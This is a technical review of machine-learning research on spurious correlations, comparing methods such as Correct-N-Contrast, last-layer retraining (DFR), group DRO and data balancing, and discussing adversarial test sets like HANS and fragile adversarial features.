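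The introduction to *Correct-N-Contrast* claims an improvement of up to 7.7 points on CelebA, from 81.1% to 88.8%. The 81.1% is the score for Just Train Twice in its original paper. But in Zhang and colleagues' table, predictive group invariance (PGI), which also doesn't use training group labels, reaches 85.3% on CelebA, so the lead over the next-best such method is 3.5 points. On Waterbirds, the original paper gives Just Train Twice 86.7%. Using that score instead of 83.8% would reduce the lead from 4.7 points to 1.8.

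Differences of this size may also not carry over to other data. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. It recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

Correct-N-Contrast is also slow to train. On CelebA, the ERM network took 3 hours and the contrastive network another 32. On Waterbirds, which has few misclassified images to sample from, the two stages took 1.5 and 1.8 hours.

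### Which part of the method helps?

Zhang and colleagues tested the sampling rule by relaxing it. In one variant, the negatives only had to have a different label from the anchor. In another, they only had to have the same ERM prediction. A third variant chose positives and negatives by label alone, which is plain supervised contrastive learning. In a separate experiment, the team kept the sampling rule but replaced the contrastive loss with the alignment loss. The table gives the results on Waterbirds.

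| Variant | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about bird | Information about background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.5% | 90.9% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Negatives by prediction only | 86.1% | 93.6% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.016 |
| Negatives by label only | 82.2% | 95.6% | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Plain supervised contrastive | 62.3% | 96.8% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
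| Alignment loss instead of contrastive loss | 88.9% | 82.3% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Plain supervised contrastive learning did no better than ERM in the worst group. When a waterbird on water is the anchor, most of its positives are also on water and most of its negatives are on land, so the background helps to tell positives from negatives. The representations learned by plain supervised contrastive learning contained as much information about the bird as those of the full method, but far more about the background.

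Among the four contrastive variants, those whose representations held less information about the background had higher worst-group accuracy. Alignment loss predicted accuracy less well. It was higher when negatives were chosen by prediction than by label, yet worst-group accuracy was higher too. On CelebA, the accuracy ranking of these two variants was also the opposite of what their alignment losses would suggest.

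The last row is harder to reconcile with either measure. Training directly on the alignment loss reduced that loss by almost two thirds, but worst-group accuracy was practically unchanged, average accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and the representations contained a lot of information about the background. Zhang and colleagues write that the contrastive loss did better on both worst-group and average accuracy. This is true on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 88.8% with the contrastive loss and 85.9% with the alignment loss, but on Waterbirds only average accuracy was better.

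Zhang et al. attribute the weaker results to the missing negatives, since the alignment loss pulls examples of the same class together but doesn't push different classes apart. The representations also contain less information about the bird, which supports this explanation. A logistic regression can still identify the background when two groups are this close together because it can magnify a small, consistent difference between them. The network's own final layer need not use that difference.

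A later paper, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), takes the final layer into account and models the representations as normally distributed clusters. In this model, worst-group error rises as the classifier's weights point more in the spurious direction, along which the representations differ by spurious attribute, and falls as the weights point more in the core direction. Background information in the representations therefore increases worst-group error to the extent that the classifier uses it.

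The sampling may also help by balancing the groups, which has little to do with contrast. A batch with about 17 images from each group is nearly balanced, and the ordinary classification loss uses the same batch. Sagawa and colleagues had already shown that balancing the groups can raise worst-group accuracy considerably. Zhang and colleagues' results with PGI, which trains a network to give similar output probabilities across the inferred groups of a class, suggest that the batches matter a great deal. PGI's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 51.0% with ordinary random batches to 79.5% with batches sampled as in Correct-N-Contrast.

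The contrastive loss seems to contribute to the gain. On the colored digits, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.4% to 77.4% as the weight of the contrastive loss increased from 0.2 to 0.8. But none of these comparisons keeps the balanced batches and removes the contrastive loss entirely, so we can't tell how much of the total gain comes from the loss.

Aligning groups without regard to class did not work. Zhang et al. tried domain-adversarial training, in which a network learns representations that prevent a second classifier from telling which group an image belongs to. When the second classifier had to identify the inferred background, worst-group accuracy was 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, below ERM on both. One likely reason is that the land and water images in Waterbirds mostly show different kinds of birds. About 98% of the land images show landbirds, while about 85% of the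 water images show waterbirds. Making the two sets of images indistinguishable as a whole would remove information about the bird as well as the background.

*SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, also compares examples within a class, but it weights pairs instead of strictly selecting them. Pairs that match only in their class label get the lowest weight, while pairs that share a class and an ID but differ in the spurious attribute get more.

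### When the inferred attributes are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the method depends on accurate stand-ins for the digits' colors. They gave it the true colors instead of ERM predictions, then replaced a share of those colors at random. They did the same for Just Train Twice. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Share of colors replaced | Just Train Twice | Correct-N-Contrast |
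|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 1% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 10% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| 25% | 43.6% | 53.2% |

Both methods got much worse, though Correct-N-Contrast lost less accuracy. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 7 points at the highest noise level, so the exact size of its advantage is uncertain. Even a noise level of 1% means replacing the colors of 480 of the 48,000 training images at random. This gives about 380 images a wrong color, and most of these then look like exceptions to the correlation. They outnumber the roughly 240 real exceptions.

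When given the true attributes, Correct-N-Contrast also did slightly better than group DRO, by 2.1 points on the digits, 0.2 on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. Each lead is smaller than the variation between runs of at least one of the two methods, so they are about equally good when group labels are available.

Real ERM predictions contain systematic errors as well as random ones. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) criticize methods of this kind for often mistaking minority examples for majority ones. Their theory for a network with one hidden layer suggests that this happens because, early in training, a strongly correlated spurious feature gains influence almost as fast as an equally strong core feature, as in the four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues.

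Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels, 95% of each are on their usual ground, and both features are equally strong. If the core feature contributes 1 to the output, the ground contributes 0.9. A cow on grass then gets an output of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$ toward "cow", and a cow on sand gets $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The network still barely classifies the cow on sand correctly, so a method that looks for misclassified examples would miss it. But the two outputs are far apart, so a method that groups examples by output could separate them. Yang and colleagues propose clustering the outputs in the first few passes through the data and sampling more heavily from the small clusters.

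Methods that infer the groups in the training data usually still need group labels for the validation data. Zhang and colleagues used these labels to choose the ERM network with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, and later to choose the contrastive network's settings and stopping time. Liu and colleagues tested how much the labels matter for Just Train Twice. When they tuned it for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results were worse than those of an ERM network tuned with group labels. But relatively few labels were enough, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% with only 119 labeled validation images, and 76.0% with half as many.

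## Has the network learned the reliable feature as well?

Zhang and colleagues designed Correct-N-Contrast to change a network's representations, because ERM representations seemed to follow the spurious attribute too closely. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ERM representations are often good enough as they are, and that only the final layer needs replacing. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works like this:

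1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. From a held-out set with group labels, keep every example of the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the representations of these examples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

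If $\hat{D}$ is the balanced set from step 3 and $f_{\text{enc}}(x)$ the representation of image $x$, step 4 minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|\hat{D}|} \sum_{(x, y) \in \hat{D}} \ell\big(w \cdot f_{\text{enc}}(x),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The $\ell_1$ penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer drops features that don't help. Its strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

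| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

Training a new last layer raises worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, and lowers average accuracy by about four points on each.

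The comparison with group DRO is not quite even, because the two methods use labeled data differently. DFR needs no group labels for the training data, but it trains on the labeled validation data, which most other methods use only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images with balanced backgrounds. If waterbirds are as common in it as in the training set, about 140 of its images show a waterbird on land, compared with 56 in the training set. So DFR probably has more exceptions to learn from than group DRO.

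### Core features in ERM networks

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Waterbirds-trained networks on images of birds against a plain gray background, which removes the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM networks trained on four versions of the data.

| Training images | Test images with backgrounds | Test images on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to label | 91.9% | 94.7% |
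| Background matches label in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches label in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained on data with no exceptions and did very badly on them, but it recognized birds on gray about as well as the first. The last row shows that backgrounds can also lower accuracy just by being unfamiliar, since that network could not have learned the correlation.

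These networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have already learned a lot about birds. Small networks without pretraining give better evidence that ERM itself learns the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained these on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit on top as the spurious feature and a harder image below as the core feature. When the digit always matched the label, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A logistic regression on their representations could still recover the core feature with high accuracy if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit didn't match the label in even 1% of the training images, the regression came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three versions.

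Even when a network's output does not depend on the harder feature, as Shah and colleagues found, the layer before the output may still represent that feature.

### How a representation can follow the background and still identify the bird

Suppose a representation has only two coordinates. The first is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the second is 3 over water and −3 over land. Two waterbirds on different backgrounds are 6 apart, while a waterbird and a landbird on the same background are only 2 apart. The alignment loss would be high and a clustering algorithm would sort the images by background, even though the first coordinate is enough to classify every bird correctly.

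If the final layer has weights of 1 and 0.5, its output for a waterbird on land is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the network classifies the bird as a landbird. A new final layer with weights of 1 and 0 classifies all four groups correctly, even though the representations are unchanged.

Something like this seems to happen in real networks. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class scores for an image are well approximated by a sum,

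$$\text{score}(\text{image}) \approx \text{score}(\text{bird alone}) + \text{score}(\text{background alone}),$$

so a strong background can outvote a correctly recognized bird. They also decoded the digits from ERM networks trained on colored digits, and got close to the best achievable accuracy even where the networks' own worst-group accuracy was 0%. Zhang and colleagues had found that such representations group largely by color. Both results can be right, because distances and clusters reflect the largest differences between representations, while a linear classifier can use a small one.

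Real coordinates separate the features less cleanly than those in the example. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted linear classifiers to the representations of Waterbirds images in a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Both the bird and the background were easy to predict, but the ordinary bird classifier had a worst-group accuracy of only 60.2%. Keeping only the 20 directions in which the representations vary most lowered this to 51.3%, which suggests that the background dominates those directions. Keeping the 100 coordinates that depended most on the bird's pixels raised it to 67.7%.

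They then used group labels to learn a linear transformation that separates bird information from background information. A classifier using only the bird part reached 78.7%, and 81.7% after they reduced that part to its 20 main directions. For comparison, classifiers trained on images with balanced backgrounds averaged 82.9%. So the two features overlap in individual coordinates, but a linear transformation can largely separate them.

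### What specialized training changes

If ERM networks already contain the core feature, group DRO might work mainly by giving it more weight in the final layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks from several training methods. DFR fits a new final layer to each network on balanced data, so any remaining difference in accuracy should come from the representations. The next table gives their worst-group accuracies before and after DFR. Group DRO used early stopping.

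| Dataset | ERM | ERM, new last layer | Group DRO | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| CelebA | 44% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 31% | 42% | 33% | 43% |
| MultiNLI | 67% | 73% | 74% | 73% |
| CivilComments | 61% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

On CelebA, group DRO's lead over ERM shrinks from 47 points to 2, and on Waterbirds a lead of 22 points disappears. Nearly all of the gain from group DRO on these datasets therefore lies in the last layer. (The CivilComments scores are higher than in the DFR table because Izmailov and colleagues merged the eight identities into one attribute. On the satellite images, both methods gain partly because the new layer trains on more recent images.)

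The same test shows what goes wrong when a network is trained too long. Without early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 68% on Waterbirds and 66% on CelebA, but a new last layer raised these to 88% and 90%. Fitting the training data perfectly, which makes group DRO fail, seems to harm mainly the weighting of the features. Changing the weight decay gave a similar result. On CelebA, ERM with no weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings before the last layer was replaced and the highest afterward.

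This method measures how well a linear classifier can extract the core feature when it has balanced data. It doesn't show that group DRO and ERM produce the same representations in other respects.

### Architecture and pretraining

The starting network affected the representations more than the training method did. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMoW and a set of chest X-rays. On all but the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with the models' average accuracy. The best model, a large convolutional network called ConvNext, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The team saw no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers, the other main type of image network.

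Pretraining mattered most on Waterbirds and FMoW, where a ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive. It made much less difference on CelebA. Pretraining with labels worked best, but methods that pretrain on unlabeled images came close.

On Waterbirds, much of the useful learning had happened before training on the dataset began. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group with only a new last layer, compared with 92.9% when the whole network was first trained on Waterbirds. For a ConvNext pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, the two figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns good features, and this also applies to the gray-background results. CelebA is somewhat better evidence, since the best result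 was 88.3% without first training the whole network on it and 92.2% with that training.

The 88.2% is also higher than Darbinyan and colleagues' 82.9% for the same kind of network. They used no penalty on the weights, and they note that other ways of fitting a linear classifier can give better results.

### Why the held-out data matter

Several papers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even if the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. If so, nobody would need group labels. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class shrink toward their average. Held-out examples don't collapse, so they might give a better final layer. But collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training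 on any of four datasets.

The evidence instead pointed to group balance. When the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, retraining gave no improvement over ERM, and with better balance worst-group accuracy rose drastically. Methods that seem to do without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

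$$\beta_{y}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label, $\beta_y$ compensates for the size of the class, and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat{p} = 0.1$ counts about 35 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat{p} = 0.99$. Exceptions to the correlation tend to have low values of $\hat{p}$, so the weighting favors the minority.

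Retraining can also fail because the representation lacks the right information, as with the cars and trucks when the digit always matched the label in training. ImageNet networks are a milder case, since they tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, and it then decided 34.0% of such conflicts by shape, up from 21.4%. Training the whole network on those images raised the share to 81.4%.

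The balanced set must contain exceptions even if the training data have none. Methods that search the training data for exceptions can't find any in that case. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that raising the correlation in Waterbirds from 95% to 100% lowered worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 46.4% for ERM, and from 79.1% to 61.5% for Learning from Failure. Learning from Failure gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network fits poorly. It still beat ERM by 15 points when the training data had no exceptions, so part of its benefit must come from something else.

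### Simple balancing against special methods

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran seven methods themselves on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, with 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset. Papers that introduce a method usually tune it carefully and copy the scores of its competitors. Four of the seven methods only balance the data, across either classes or groups, by subsampling or by drawing rare examples more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets, with settings chosen first by worst-group validation accuracy and then by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

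| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group DRO leads in the first column only because of MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and group subsampling scored 68.9%. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO, and trains about seven times faster. It was also the only method that kept its accuracy when Idrissi and colleagues trained without early stopping and with only weak weight decay, as the theory of subsampling would predict.

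MultiNLI differs because only about 7% of its training examples contain a negation word, so the spurious feature can't dominate. Subsampling the six groups to equal size leaves about 9,100 of 206,175 examples, which discards most of the data to remove a mild correlation. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is why group DRO has an advantage on MultiNLI.

Without group labels to choose settings, every method loses between 10 and 24 points. Group DRO tuned without these labels reaches 65.6%, below the 73.5% of ERM tuned with them, even though group DRO still has group labels for the whole training set. A small validation set with group labels can therefore help more than group labels for all the training data. With careful tuning, ERM alone reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, so some of the gains that papers attribute to a method come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

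### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

The largest comparison, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), trained over 10,000 models to evaluate 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical data. In its main ranking, the methods had no group labels for training or tuning, so those designed to balance groups balanced classes instead.

The top three methods all retrain the last layer. DFR averaged 66.2% accuracy in the worst group, and two versions of classifier retraining, an earlier method that balances classes, averaged 66.1% and 65.4%. Group DRO followed at 64.5%, simple class resampling at 64.3%, Just Train Twice at 60.1%, and ERM at 59.9%. Learning from Failure came last at 52.9%.

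DFR's first place depends on a few datasets. It did slightly worse than ERM on six of the 12, and nearly half of its average lead over ERM comes from the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, where class resampling did almost as well. Most of DFR's lead over class resampling comes from Waterbirds, where DFR scored 89.0% and class resampling 70.0%. DFR usually trains its last layer on the validation set, which in Waterbirds has balanced backgrounds. If it did so here, balancing the classes also balanced the groups, and DFR needed no group labels.

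Yang and colleagues also balanced either the representation learning or the final layer, and averaged the results by the main problem in each dataset:

| Main problem in the dataset | Balanced representation learning | Balanced final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some classes rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attribute values rare in every class | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some attribute values absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

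The figures are changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM. They are consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' findings on spurious correlations, but ERM representations are not sufficient for every type of shift. If a kind of background is absent from the training data, neither form of balancing helps.

A model with high worst-group accuracy may also have other weaknesses. Across models, worst-group accuracy correlated negatively with worst-case precision, which is low when many of the examples a model assigns to some class don't belong there. In medical screening, low precision could mean many false alarms.

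### Choosing a model without group labels

Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy can substitute for group labels in validation. It is the accuracy on whichever label the model gets wrong most often, so it requires only ordinary labels. On six datasets, stopping training at the best worst-class accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average, compared with stopping at the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the best average accuracy reduced it by 15.0 points. The large losses that Idrissi and colleagues reported are therefore partly due to using average accuracy as the criterion.

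On CelebA, though, the substitute still lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, with wide variation between models. One possible reason is that blond men are only about 6% of the blond people in the training data. If the validation data are similar, a model could misclassify every blond man and lose only about 6 points of accuracy on the blond class.

Estimating accuracy from unlabeled data doesn't solve the problem either. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested algorithms that predict a model's accuracy on new data without labels, and found that they fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations. The same kind of algorithm worked reasonably well on groups without such correlations.

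### Newer comparisons

Recent work ranks the methods differently, mainly because it tests them under different conditions. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares DFR and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better when training data was scarce and few exceptions were available for validation. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It changes images just enough to flip the network's answer and adds the changed images to the training data. Unlike the other four methods, it needs no group labels. The study applied group DRO to a network that was already biased, so the result may underestimate how well group DRO works when used from the start of training.

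The leading scores on the standard benchmarks are now close together. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs, the comparison table in *SAGE* (2026) lists DFR at 72.8% and DISC, which uses no group labels, at 73.5%. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

Small leads like this may not last if the makeup of the minority group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most of the existing methods fell notably. In a similar test on CelebA, the accuracy of PDE, a leading method, fell by about 34.7%, although it had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data.

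## What happens on adversarial data?

Adversarial data are inputs that someone has chosen or altered because a model is likely to get them wrong, whereas a new hospital or camera breaks a spurious correlation by accident. Researchers use the term for test sets written so that a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and for ordinary inputs with a small, calculated change. Models fail on the two kinds for partly different reasons, and training that protects a model from calculated changes can make it rely more on spurious features.

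### A test set written against a shortcut

The best-known test set designed to make a shortcut fail is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It uses the entailment task from MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MultiNLI predict that a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". It also predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge", which is wrong.

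In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation and still rely on word overlap for the rest. The pairs where the rule applies make up only 0.6% of the training set, so an ordinary test hardly measures how a model handles them.

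HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, made from 30 templates. In every pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first, and in half of the pairs the first sentence entails the second. Some pairs test narrower versions of the rule, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first ("The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced") or a complete clause within it ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept"). BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, the dataset it was trained on. Its scores on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, are below.

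| Pairs in HANS | Rule is right | Rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken stretch | 99% | 4% |
| Complete clause | 98% | 16% |

The last column is in effect the accuracy on minority groups. But HANS is not a pure group shift, because its template sentences also differ from those that crowd workers wrote for MultiNLI. Crowd workers found the test hard too, averaging 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they don't seem to have used the rule.

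McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% in all six categories, and its accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed. BERT can therefore do the task when the training data include enough examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. But when the team left out the passive sentences that do entail their partner, BERT got none of that type right at test time. The passives still in the added data were all examples of non-entailment, so BERT probably learned a new shortcut that treats passives as a sign of non-entailment.

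BERT's scores on HANS are now mainly of historical interest. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT again. It scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. These figures imply an accuracy of about 97% where the rule is right and 7% where it is wrong. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that they did not train on MultiNLI, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI. HANS had been public for years by then, so GPT-4o may have seen some of it in training.

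A higher score on HANS doesn't always mean better reasoning. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text, its score rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MultiNLI. They explain that the diagrams made small differences between sentences look larger, so the model rejected entailment more often. That helps on HANS because its difficult pairs are the ones where the first sentence doesn't entail the second.

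Small models trained in the standard way still fail on adversarial data. In *UNMASK*, BERT got 9.5% right on sentence pairs that contain the same words but where predicting the label from shared words gives the wrong answer. Training it to discount the cues that the paper's method had found raised this to 54.3%, but the result varied by about 19 points between three runs, so it is unclear whether the model does better than chance.

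### Features that a tiny change can reverse

An attacker who knows the network behind an image classifier can calculate how to change each pixel of a photograph so that the network mislabels it. The changes can be too small for a person to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such failures come from the data, which contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Many researchers had previously treated these failures as flaws in the network.

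They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0,$$

so it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

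Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust, or fragile in this report, if it is useful but does not stay even weakly correlated with the label under attack. Suppose a faint texture makes certain pixels 0.01 brighter than average in photographs of cows and 0.01 darker in photographs of camels. After scaling, $y \cdot f(x)$ is 1 for every photograph, so the texture is a perfect predictor. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can turn 0.01 into −0.02, which makes $y \cdot f(x)$ equal to −2, so the texture now indicates the wrong animal.

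Their main experiment tests whether networks really learn from such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labeled images.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a different class, such as "cat".
3. Change the pixels slightly until the network answers "cat". A person still sees a dog.
4. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered, correctly labeled ones.

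To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled throughout. In one version, the team chose each image's new class at random. In the other, they gave all images of a class the same wrong label, so every dog became a "cat". The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 and of a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
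| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed version is more convincing because the visible features of a dog predict "cat" in training, so a network that learned them would label new dogs as cats. The trained network can only have reached 43.7% by learning something in the alterations that also occurs in real photographs of cats. A critic found that the alterations in the random version also carry a little information from robust features, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy.

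Ilyas and colleagues also built images that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the resulting network had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Fragile features help explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data probably learn the same fragile features.

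The experiments show that networks use fragile features, but not that these features explain every successful attack. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite attacks from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in the weights of one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which fragile features count as useful only if a network can learn good representations from them alone.

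### Fragile and spurious are different properties

A feature can be fragile, spurious, both or neither, and the cow-and-camel photographs could contain all four kinds.

| | Small changes can't reverse it | Small changes can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the label in every setting of interest** | The animal's outline | Fine detail in the animal's coat |
| **Fails in some settings** | Grass or sand | A faint pattern from the camera used for most of the cows |

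The background of a photograph is a spurious feature that resists adversarial attack, because changing each pixel by 1% cannot turn a meadow into a desert. Conversely, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features belong to parts of the object that people also use to recognize it, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These features are not spurious, because they would predict the label in any photograph that shows them clearly.

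Someone who expects attacks could count attacked photographs among the settings of interest, and every fragile feature would then be spurious by the definition used here. Distinguishing fragile features from spurious ones is still useful, because protecting against one can reduce protection against the other. Ilyas and colleagues also define usefulness on a single distribution. Their test images come from the same collections as their training images, so we can't infer from the 43.7% accuracy whether the fragile features would still predict the label if the camera changed.

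### Why resisting attacks can favor the background

The usual defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered at each step to raise its loss as much as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that this increased reliance on spurious features in most of their experiments. If attacks worked mainly through spurious features, adversarial training should have reduced that reliance.

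They explain it with a linear regression that predicts $Y$ from core and spurious features $X$ with weights $\theta$. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ whose $\ell_p$ norm is at most $\epsilon$. For normally distributed features, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \leq \epsilon} \big(Y - \langle X + \delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2\Big] = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \epsilon \lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,$$

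where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the error without an attack, $c_1$ is about 0.80, $c_2$ is about 0.36, and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The attack therefore acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, and the attacker's limit determines how to measure that size.

Suppose one core and one spurious feature almost always have the same value. Weights of 1 and 0 then predict nearly as well as weights of ½ and ½. If the attacker's change is limited in Euclidean length ($\ell_2$), the penalty depends on the Euclidean length of the weights, which falls from 1 to 0.71 when the weight is split. If the sum of all the changes is limited ($\ell_1$), the penalty depends on the largest weight, which falls from 1 to ½. Splitting the weight helps under both limits because the attacker has to spread the change over more features. If only the largest single change is limited ($\ell_\infty$), the penalty depends on the sum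 of the weights, which is 1 either way. Splitting doesn't help in this case because the attacker can change every feature by the full amount.

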